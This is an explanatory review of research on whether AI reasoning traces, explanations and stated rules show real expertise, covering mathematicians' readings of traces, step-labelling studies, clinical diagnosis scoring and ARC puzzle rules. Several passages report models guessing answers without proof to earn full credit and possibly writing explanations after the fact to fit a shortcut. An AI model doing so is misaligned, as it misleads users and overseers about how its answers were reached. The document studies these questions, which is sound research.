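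In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" of the model's reasoning, which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another of the company's models, although Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. Some mathematicians have read raw traces, but outsiders have mostly had to work from documents like this.

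A reader who sees only a summary of the trace can't tell whether a cue it doesn't mention was missing from the trace or dropped by the summariser. Young's comparison of traces with final answers shows how much a model can leave out when it writes for the user. If a summary sets out a clean derivation, the model may have found it in that order, after many failed attempts, or by guessing the result and working backwards. An outsider also can't cut the trace short or insert an error in it to see whether the answer changes.

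Results from open models provide only partial evidence about commercial ones. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial models, and successes may not either. Someone reading the summary of a mathematical proof can still check whether the argument is sound, which may be all the mathematics requires, but can't tell from the summary whether the model used that argument to reach its answer.

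## What do experts find when they read reasoning traces?

A trace may leave out how the model reached its answer, but an expert can still judge what it contains. A mathematician can check whether a theorem is stated correctly, whether one step follows from another, and whether a professional would try the approach. Few experts outside the leading AI companies have been able to do this, because those companies withhold raw traces.

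### Mathematicians read o3-mini-high

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 raw traces from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI supplied the traces after running the model on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. The model answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly.

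The mathematicians all found the model extremely knowledgeable. For about 66 percent of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant mathematical results. It generally did this fairly well even when the problem's author had hidden the techniques needed. This is some evidence that the model could see past surface features, as Chi and colleagues' doctoral students did with physics problems, although 3 out of 5 is a modest mark.

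But about 75 percent of the traces contained hallucinations, often incorrectly recalled terms and formulas. One mathematician noted that the model would name the right formula, fail to reproduce it, and put an ellipsis in brackets where the details should have been. Another compared the model to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can drop many names but hasn't absorbed the material. Knowing which result is relevant is part of expertise, and a professional who forgot the details would look them up. One of the mathematicians thought that searching the literature would help the model a great deal.

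The model also guessed. In one case, it spotted a pattern and used it to get the correct answer without trying to prove it. FrontierMath checks only final answers, so the guess earned full credit. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the 13 correct solutions. Mathematicians guess patterns too, but they then try to prove them, partly because some patterns hold for the first few cases and fail later. A model that skips the proof will get those problems wrong without any sign of the error.

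The readers disagreed about how human the reasoning looked. Some saw curiosity and skill at choosing experiments that took little effort. One complained that the model relied on a few ideas and made no real progress once it had used them up. Epoch AI did not examine whether the traces were faithful. The sample was also small, and newer models have long since replaced o3-mini-high.

### Readings of newer models

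The closest comparable reading of a 2026 model's trace is in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), where Alon, Bloom and colleagues discuss an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem and quote a few lines from its chain of thought. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In one passage, the model writes that the best arrangements of points can always be described algebraically, though the description may be enormously complicated. It adds that this complication may be "a source of possible counterexamples" and that number fields, the algebraic systems it went on to use, are worth examining further. Epoch AI's readers had found little of this kind of creativity in o3-mini-high.

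Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model searches for ideas less efficiently than people do, but he added that a lot of further thinking might lie behind each written step. The model built its proof on one kind of infinite sequence of number fields, though another kind would have been slightly simpler to write down. The mathematicians could not tell why from the chain of thought, although one line refers to possible "nuisances" with the simpler kind.

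These comments are much weaker evidence about the typical trace than Epoch AI's study, which included 16 failures. They concern one exceptional success, and OpenAI published only an abridged version of the chain of thought.

Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) plan a more systematic reading in medicine. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes their plan to test six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without extended reasoning. Clinicians will rate the written reasoning on 13 aspects, using a description of what each score should look like. The researchers say these ratings will measure the quality of the reasoning, not its faithfulness. They expect results in winter 2027.

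### Labelling each step

Expert reading is slow, so several groups have used language models to label the steps of many thousands of traces. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including logical coherence, awareness of one's own knowledge, organising facts by cause and effect, and backtracking. Another element, fitting one's thinking to the structure of the domain, comes from Chi and colleagues' study of physicists. Li and Kargupta's team looked for these elements in about 192,000 traces from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

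Nearly every element appeared in the models' traces, but models differed from people in when the elements appeared and how well they revealed trouble. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and did not know, whereas models' traces were still highly coherent when their answers were wrong. A reader who judges a trace by its coherence will therefore notice a struggling person more easily than a struggling model.

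Models also tended to start building a solution before they had described the problem. In both groups, successful reasoning began with identifying the relevant features and constraints, much as Chi and colleagues' physicists recognized that a problem had a "before and after" and then chose a law. When the researchers instructed models to follow the order found in successful traces, the strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, while weaker models lost accuracy. The strongest models therefore had abilities they did not use unless instructed, a gap between competence and performance.

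A second labelling scheme comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes such as reading the problem, analysing it, exploring ideas, carrying out a plan and checking the result. He later added monitoring, in which solvers comment on how the work is going. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added a label for stating the answer and applied the scheme to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 labelled the sentences and matched the human label on 86 percent of the 7,067 that people had also labelled.

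DeepSeek-R1 spent 9 percent of its text exploring and 10 percent checking, compared with 3 and 5 percent for GPT-4o, which does not write a separate reasoning trace. To find the sequences of labels that best separated one kind of text from another, the researchers used mutual information:

I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) log [ p(x, g) / ( p(x) p(g) ) ]

X indicates whether a sequence occurs in a text, G indicates which group of models or texts the text came from, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. The result is zero if the sequence is equally common in every group. Switching from exploring to monitoring ranked first both when the researchers compared traces with final answers and when they compared traces with the responses of non-reasoning models.

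The same switch was associated with correct answers in a sample of 500 traces from five open-source reasoning models. Exploration made up a larger share of traces with wrong answers, and these traces more often went straight from exploring to checking or answering. These patterns may partly reflect problem difficulty, which the analysis did not include, because harder problems lead to both more exploring and more wrong answers.

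The labels also describe only what a sentence appears to do, not how well it does it. A sentence that introduces a check gets the same label whether the check is careful or empty. Zhao and colleagues also found that models sometimes ignore their own correct checks.

### Checking facts and measuring progress

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the content of each step in two ways, one for whether its facts are right and one for how far it moves towards the answer. For medical questions, GPT-4o splits the response into t steps, extracts the fact each step relies on, and compares it with medical textbooks. Each step scores c = 1 if the fact agrees with the textbooks and 0 if it does not. The knowledge index is the average:

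KI = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ) / t

To measure progress, a separate model reads the question and the steps so far, and the researchers calculate how likely it considers the correct answer. They express this as perplexity (PPL), which is 1 if the model is certain of the correct answer and rises as that answer becomes less likely. The information gain of step i is the fall in perplexity that it brings, and the score for the whole response is the average over its steps:

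ΔPPLᵢ = PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ

ΔI = (ΔPPL₁ + ΔPPL₂ + … + ΔPPLₜ) / t

Information gain more often means a fall in entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses this textbook definition, IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H is entropy. It can give the opposite result from a measure based on the perplexity of the right answer, because a step that makes a model surer of a wrong answer lowers the entropy but raises that perplexity.

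Neither the knowledge index nor information gain is enough alone, because a step can move towards the right answer while relying on a false fact, and a true fact can be irrelevant. In one example, a model chose fluorometholone, a steroid, without considering ketotifen, which would have had fewer side effects. Every medical fact in its reasoning was correct. The knowledge index can't detect this omission because it checks only the facts the model mentions.

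*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) similarly shows that wrong answers can come with mostly accurate reasoning. It scores the precision of the knowledge in a model's reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, precision was 99.3 percent when the final answer was right and 84.7 percent when it was wrong.

A less obvious weakness of the information-gain score is that it favors responses with fewer steps. Each step begins at the perplexity where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel and the average over t steps is (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t. If perplexity falls from 9 to 3, a response with six steps scores 1 and a response with twelve steps scores 0.5, regardless of which steps lowered it. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that training on worked examples cut information gain by 38.9 percent on average, because the same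 training also made responses wordier. The score also measures how informative the text is to a different model, so it can't show whether the model that wrote a step used it.

The paper's results for medicine fit the psychologists' view that expertise is specific to one domain. The researchers gave the same medical training to two models with 7 billion parameters. One was an ordinary Qwen model, and the other had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming. After the medical training, the ordinary model averaged 52.8 percent on five medical tests and the other averaged 38.1 percent. On four of the five tests, accuracy correlated more strongly with the knowledge index than with information gain. These correlations come from a handful of small models, so they are only suggestive.

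### Behaviours that go with right answers

Readers are often impressed when a model stops, doubts itself and corrects a mistake. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether such behaviours go with correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces and responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six tests of text and image questions. Where possible, they compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours each trace contained. For each behaviour b, the researchers then calculated what they call its lift:

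Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The behaviours that were much more common in reasoning models had low or even negative lift.

| Behaviour | Share of reasoning models' traces | Share of comparison models' responses | Lift on text questions (points) | Lift on image questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
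| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | about the same | about the same | +79.6 | +72.2 |

A low lift does not mean that a behaviour is useless. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, and a model that corrects itself has usually made a mistake first. Among traces with at least one detected failure, self-correction went with a 39-point higher chance of a correct answer. Nyandwi and colleagues also define a recovery rate, the share of traces with at least one failure that still end correctly:

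Recovery = P(correct | at least one failure)

On problems from the MATH set, it was 40.8 percent for reasoning models and 17.8 percent for the others. Much of the reasoning models' gain there seems to come from recovering from mistakes.

To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematical problems eight times and compared its attempts at the same problem. In the model's reasoning version, the accuracy gap between attempts with and without self-correction was 27 percentage points in favor of self-correction. Acknowledging uncertainty made almost no difference (1 point). The 27-point gap is a good reason not to dismiss self-correction as superficial, at least in a small model. In a family of models that also handle images, the gap fell from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 points at 32 billion.

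The very high lift for well-fitted confidence needs more caution because GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it judged whether a model's confidence suited the strength of its reasoning. A judge who knows that an answer is wrong will probably find confidence in it unjustified. On text questions, 99.6 percent of the traces marked as having well-fitted confidence reached the correct answer, as one would expect if the label partly reflected whether the answer was correct. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that GPT-4o rarely gave this label to correct answers it considered lucky guesses. But GPT-4o made both judgments, so they are not independent. Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't solve this either. Self-correction is easier to identify from the text alone, so its figures are probably more reliable.

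*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests, from controlled experiments with reinforcement learning, why training might make a behaviour common when it has so little connection with being right. Training taught models to match each kind of problem with the reasoning pattern that worked best on it. If the training set contained many problems of one kind, the matching pattern became common. Backtracking may therefore be frequent because it suited many of the training problems, so a reader can learn little from its frequency about whether it helped with the problem at hand.

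Non-reasoning models scored higher than reasoning models on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, with 58.4 percent compared with 54.1 percent. They also skipped necessary steps more often, in 34.2 percent of responses compared with 20.3 percent. Nyandwi and colleagues call these omissions shortcuts, and think they worked because the test rewards quick recognition of an argument's form. Chess masters also see good moves through quick recognition, so a reader can't tell from a missing step whether the model recognised the deep structure of the argument or a surface feature that happened to go with it.

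### Do good explanations rule out pattern matching?

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), a large study of hospital patients, draws a much stronger conclusion from written reasoning. It tested ten models on the records of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and laboratory results. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for 300 of the cases and explained their reasoning. Three language models then scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning from 1 to 5. All ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses the hospital's doctors had recorded on the ward.

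Across about 3,000 case-model pairs, the diagnosis and reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues say their study cannot fully answer whether models reason like physicians, but they conclude that the close connection "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

A correlation between diagnosis scores and reasoning scores doesn't show that the reasoning led to the diagnosis, because a model that diagnosed by a shortcut and then wrote an explanation to fit would produce the same correlation. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray comes from a portable machine, then justifies the diagnosis with what he knows from textbooks. When the patient does have pneumonia, he cites the fever, the cough and the white patch on the lung, as the specialists did, and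 scores 5 for both diagnosis and reasoning. When the patient has a broken hip and healthy lungs, his case for pneumonia matches nothing in the specialists' account, and he scores 1 for both. Across a mix of these cases, the two scores would correlate perfectly, even though he based every diagnosis on the type of X-ray machine.

The study's method makes this a real possibility. The researchers asked each model to justify its diagnosis with clinical reasoning, so they were scoring an explanation in the answer, not a raw trace. They scored it on how closely it matched the specialists' causal account. A model that named the wrong disease could hardly match that account, while one that named the right disease had a good chance of matching it even if it wrote the explanation after choosing the diagnosis.

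The same jury also gave both scores, so its opinion of the diagnosis could have influenced how it scored the reasoning. It did not see the patients' notes and couldn't check whether the findings cited in an explanation were real. The paper states in one place that the jury did not see the specialists' reasoning, although the scoring rule requires a comparison with it. If the jury had only the specialists' diagnosis to go on, the two scores were bound to be close.

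Readers can score a model's reasoning generously when its diagnosis is right, as one of the paper's examples shows. A patient had collapsed with weakness on the right side and difficulty speaking. The specialists diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, and a key step in their reasoning was that the brain scan showed no bleeding. The model reached the same general diagnosis, but wrote only that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without saying what the scan showed. Human specialists gave this explanation 5 out of 5.

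The correlation is evidence against a cruder kind of pattern matching, in which a model names the right disease but can make only generic remarks about it. A model needs considerable medical knowledge to connect a disease with a particular patient's blood tests and symptoms, even if it does so after choosing the diagnosis. But it is still unknown whether the model used that knowledge to reach the diagnosis. A better test would be to change a finding that should change the diagnosis, because a model that relied on a shortcut would tend to keep its old answer.

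### Writing like an expert

A model's expert style may come simply from the text it was trained on. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice. They had 630 remarks from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems on a computer. At each point, the model had to produce what a student might say next.

The students spoke in fragments. After one of them said only "Two atoms", the model said it would go step by step and then solved the whole problem. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed far more closely from what came before. Giving it more information about the problem widened these differences. It also overestimated the students, putting their average chance of getting the next step right at 69 percent, or 83 percent with the extra information, when they succeeded only about 36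 percent of the time.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that the model writes this way because its training text contains mostly finished, expert solutions without false starts. They did not test that explanation. They also gave the model only a simple instruction, and a more detailed description of how novices talk might have worked better. Still, if a model writes like an expert when told to write like a beginner, its polish is poor evidence of what it knows, just as eloquence is poor evidence of expertise in Larrick and Feiler's example of the astrologer.

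Raw reasoning traces are usually much messier than GPT-4.1's answers, but that isn't a good reason to trust them more. Training can make hesitation common, and Nyandwi and colleagues found that expressions of doubt had little or no useful connection with being right.

Experts can draw firmer conclusions from mistakes than from sound steps. A misquoted formula or an unproved guess shows at least that this piece of reasoning can't support the answer, whatever went on inside the model. A sound step is harder to interpret because the model might have used it, added it afterwards or reproduced it from something similar in its training data. Specific, unfamiliar content is the most convincing, for the reason Ericsson and Simon gave about people who name the particular subgoals that suit a problem. The passage on number fields is hard to explain as imitation of expert style alone, since most experts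 believed the conjecture and had not looked there for a counterexample. An explanation of a routine case of pneumonia is much weaker evidence, because medical textbooks contain many similar explanations.

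## Do the rules a model states capture the underlying principle?

A model can choose an answer and then write an explanation to fit it. A general rule is easier to check because it also applies to other cases, so researchers sometimes ask a model for a rule along with its answer and grade the two separately. The separate grades provide information that accuracy alone doesn't. A right answer with a poor rule suggests a shortcut, and a wrong answer with a good rule suggests that the model misapplied the rule.

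### Four rules for one puzzle

The method works best on puzzles whose designers had a particular rule in mind. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of such puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, from 2023, is an easier set built around 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. It has ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids for each puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks.

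In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these tasks to the reasoning models o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic). Each model had to return a finished grid and state a rule. The researchers read each rule and classified it as intended if it captured the designers' idea, unintended if it fit all the example pairs in some other way, or incorrect if it did not fit the examples. They also classified rules that people had written for the same tasks in an earlier study.

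In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. One person and Claude Sonnet 4 each stated almost exactly that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. The models had received the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In the examples, the top and bottom objects happened to come first in Gemini's order, so its rule was unintended rather than incorrect, although its answer for the test grid was wrong. o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which did not fit every example.

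An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver must identify the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often and return the second smallest, and its answer was correct. Both rules give 5 for a row coded 3, 5, 8. If the order were 5, 3, 8, the middle colour would be 3, but Claude's rule would still give 5.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

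The main comparison allowed the models a medium amount of reasoning and let them run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids, text input | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids, image input | Intended rules, image input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

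People got 73 percent of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did with text. But only about 7 percent of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with just over 27 percent for o3 and Gemini and about 19 percent for Claude. Objects and shapes appeared more often in people's rules, while cells, rows and values appeared more often in the models' rules.

Models answered correctly far more often when they stated the intended rule. The published percentages imply that on text puzzles, o3's grid was correct about 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55 percent when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95 and 54 percent for Gemini, and 77 and 36 percent for Claude. Some of this difference may arise because models miss the intended rule more often on hard puzzles. Still, the unintended rules fit every example, so checking them against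 the examples would not have shown that they would fail.

In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the original ARC puzzles with the digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "?". Its accuracy in two runs was 77 and 81 percent with digits but 63 and 67 percent with symbols. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model depend on the digits. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a model to read.

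### How far the comparison holds

The difference between models and people is less certain than the main figures suggest. People saw the puzzles as images, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if they worked from digits. The researchers also could not classify about 19 percent of the human rules for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would rise from 7 to 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. If they are left out, it is about 9 percent. The earlier study did not collect people's rules for wrong grids.

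Classifying the rules took judgement, and when four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed on about 85 percent of them on average. When each model did 48 of the text tasks three times, the overall proportion of rules in each class hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54 to 56 percent of tasks. A single stated rule is therefore better evidence about one attempt than about how a model generally solves that puzzle.

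It is also uncertain whether the models used the rules they stated. In every condition, the stated rule matched the model's grid more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not the grid was correct. The rules were therefore probably connected to the grids, but a model could have found the grid some other way and then written a rule to match it.

Finally, an unintended rule may be valid. A few examples always fit more than one rule, and Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended ones wrong. One puzzle asks which shape is at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works for all three test grids because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one, so it fills less of its rectangle. But a hollow ring on top of the stack would also fill little of its rectangle, and the rule could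 pick the ring instead.

### Right rules with the wrong answer

When the tasks were shown as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5 percent of the tasks but got 5.8 percent of the grids right. Many of the mistakes came from misreading the picture, such as misjudging the size of the grid, putting objects slightly out of place or confusing colours. Beger and colleagues found visual errors like these in 49 percent of o3's answers, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's.

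The models' performance therefore overstated their competence with text and understated it with images. Scores can also understate competence when correct answers are in the wrong format. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2 percent on the text puzzles, but 72.5 percent when the researchers also accepted correct grids in a layout they hadn't requested.

### Ten tests for each rule

One test grid may not be enough to expose a rule that works only some of the time. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that makes new puzzles by combining a layout of objects, a way to select some of them, and an action to perform on the selection. Their set, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, and each puzzle has three examples and ten test inputs. The researchers reviewed all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that were inconsistent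 or ambiguous. They tested only open-weight models and graded only the models' output grids.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23 percent, and no other model solved all ten more often. If the model had either found the whole rule or missed it completely on each puzzle, both figures would have been about 63 percent. If its mistakes had been random and equally likely on every grid, it would have solved all ten on only about 1 percent of puzzles. The results lie between these extremes. The model could often have found a rule that was partly right, or found the right rule and made mistakes applying it, but it is hard to tell which without stated rules.

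Flawed puzzles probably don't explain the low figure, because the models between them solved all ten inputs on 69 percent of the puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B did best when the rule depended on position, scoring 83 percent on puzzles about centres. It did much worse when it had to compare or count, scoring 36 percent on "same or different" puzzles and 33 percent on counting puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small model from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten inputs for 2 percent of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and for 58 percent when given 24. Three examples may fit too many possible rules for a model with no other knowledge of the puzzles to find the right one.

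The researchers then looked for signs of shared principles inside the larger models by recording each model's internal activity after it had read the three examples and measuring how similar this activity was across puzzles. In Qwen3.5-27B, the activity was more similar for two puzzles that used the same action, such as recolouring or removing objects, than for two that used different actions in up to 73.4 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent by chance. The figure fell only to 71.6 percent among puzzles that looked similar. At the same layer of the network, the corresponding figure was 64.5 percent for puzzles that shared a concept and 57.7 percent for puzzles that shared a way of selecting objects.

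This is evidence that the model represents something more abstract than the grids' appearance. But it doesn't distinguish the intended rule for the top-and-bottom puzzle from Gemini's unintended one. Both rules remove two objects and differ only in how they select them, and selection was the property the model's internal activity reflected least. Mondorf and colleagues add that the link to behaviour is only correlational, since they did not test whether changing this activity would change the model's answers.

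### A model sorts physics problems

Chi and colleagues found in 1981 that physicists, unlike novices, group problems by the principle that solves them. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave a similar task to GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. The original problems were no longer available, so he used 60 multiple-choice questions from final exams in two physics courses he had taught. He uploaded them together and asked the model to sort them by how similar their solutions were.

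The model used categories such as "Forces & Newton's laws", "Momentum & collisions", "Circuits" and "Optics", none of them based on a surface feature such as a car or a graph. Kortemeyer places the categories between surface features and principles so abstract that they would group mechanics with electricity, and calls the result "not novice-like". It was not fully expert-like either, because although momentum is a principle, circuits and optics are topics, and a student could reproduce many of the categories from a textbook's chapter headings.

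Kortemeyer ran the task once, without a human comparison group, and told the model to group the problems by solution. The 1981 study is also so well known that the training data probably included descriptions of how physicists sort problems. The result shows that GPT-5 Thinking can produce a sensible classification, but not that it uses those categories when solving problems.

Kortemeyer's other test is more informative about that. A woman stands on a scale in an elevator that is accelerating upward, and the student must work out what the scale reads. The next part moves the elevator to the Moon but keeps the tension in the cable the same. The last part returns to Earth and replaces the woman with a toddler who has a fifth of her mass. GPT-5 Thinking first derived a general formula for the reading:

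N = (m / M) × T

Here m is the passenger's mass, M is the total mass of the elevator and passenger, and T is the tension in the cable. Gravity does not appear in the formula, so the reading on the Moon is the same 645 newtons as on Earth. The toddler's reading is 137 newtons, slightly more than a fifth of the woman's, because the total mass is smaller. Students who put numbers into formulas straight away tend to recalculate the Moon reading unnecessarily and divide the woman's reading by five to get the toddler's. The model avoided both mistakes, but the solution may have been in its training data, because Kortemeyer had published a study of this problem about ten years earlier.

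### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams for people depend on this link between defining a concept and applying it. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every common misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly too.

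To state this exactly, the paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible definition or example x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

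A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers every question in S correctly but still interprets the concept differently from f\*, the correct interpretation. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, an exam designed for people may not show whether a model understands them.

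Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could apply concepts they had defined correctly. The models correctly defined the 32 concepts, drawn from literature, game theory and psychology, 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40 percent of the time to edit an example as asked. For judging whether something was an example, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55, but this is the error rate doubled so that guessing would score 1, so the models were wrong about 27 percent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

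The paper argues that no person would give this combination of answers. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. The paper tested no people, so it can't show how much larger this gap is in models than in people. The post also argues that doubling the error rates exaggerates them, so it halves all the figures. But the paper doubled only the rate for judging examples, so the two 40 percent figures should stand. Even with its lower figures, the post accepts that people would probably fail less often than the models did.

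The results of another test in the paper are harder to explain by memorised definitions. The researchers asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its own text was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models were much more consistent, with o3-mini scoring 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 applied concepts no better overall than the non-reasoning models. Its mistakes may therefore have been more like a person's, in that it used one wrong idea of a concept consistently.

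### Contradicting a correct rule

Newer models also have trouble using a rule in different ways. For *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 400 of the original ARC puzzles. The models had to solve each puzzle in the usual way and complete five other tasks: write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, create another pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. They solved 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five other tasks on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles written by the researchers, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8 percent.

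Some of this drop is expected by chance, because a solver with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The researchers therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when it did five different tasks, and in 20.2 percent when it repeated one kind of task five times. Using a rule in different ways exposed extra failures, but most of the unreliability was there even when the task stayed the same.

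The researchers also looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. The wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21 percent of the time, which they take as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a low figure is almost inevitable, because most wrong answers are inconsistent with a correct program. Each task also began in a new conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again from the examples. A person who had already found the rule would probably remember it.

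*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes a similar gap in simple arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 could not reliably compare decimals such as 9.9 and 9.11, but when asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and compared the same pair correctly as an example. The paper concludes that language models explain a method and apply it through separate pathways that are not automatically connected. A simpler possibility is that the model got the example right because it was writing out the steps.

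The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models answer direct questions about what story characters think or know with how well they apply that information, for instance to predict what a character will do. On a set of stories called SimpleToM, the models were 21 to 72 percentage points less accurate at applying the information. On another set, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, DynToM, a Qwen model was 7.3 points better at applying the information than at answering direct questions. The researchers also recovered part of the lost accuracy, so in at least some cases the models had the knowledge but failed to use it.

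## What happens when a familiar problem is changed so that the shortcut fails?

Researchers can test for a shortcut by taking a case the model answers correctly, changing the detail that decides the answer, and seeing whether the model's answer changes too. The model doesn't have to explain anything. Suppose one doctor diagnoses pneumonia by examining the lungs, and another by whether staff bring a portable machine to the bedside. Both are right about a feverish patient who has pneumonia. If the same patient's lungs are clear and staff still bring the machine, only the first doctor changes the diagnosis.

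A model may keep its old answer for reasons other than relying on a shortcut. The altered problem may be harder than the original, or the new detail may not determine the answer. The test is only as reliable as the evidence that the new answer is right and that someone with the relevant knowledge would find it.

### Changes that should make no difference

Other tests change something that doesn't matter, such as the patient's name, so the answer or at least the method should stay the same. A model that fails after such a change was relying on the wording or the particular numbers. We learn less when a model passes, because the doctor who relies on the machine would also pass if only the name changed.

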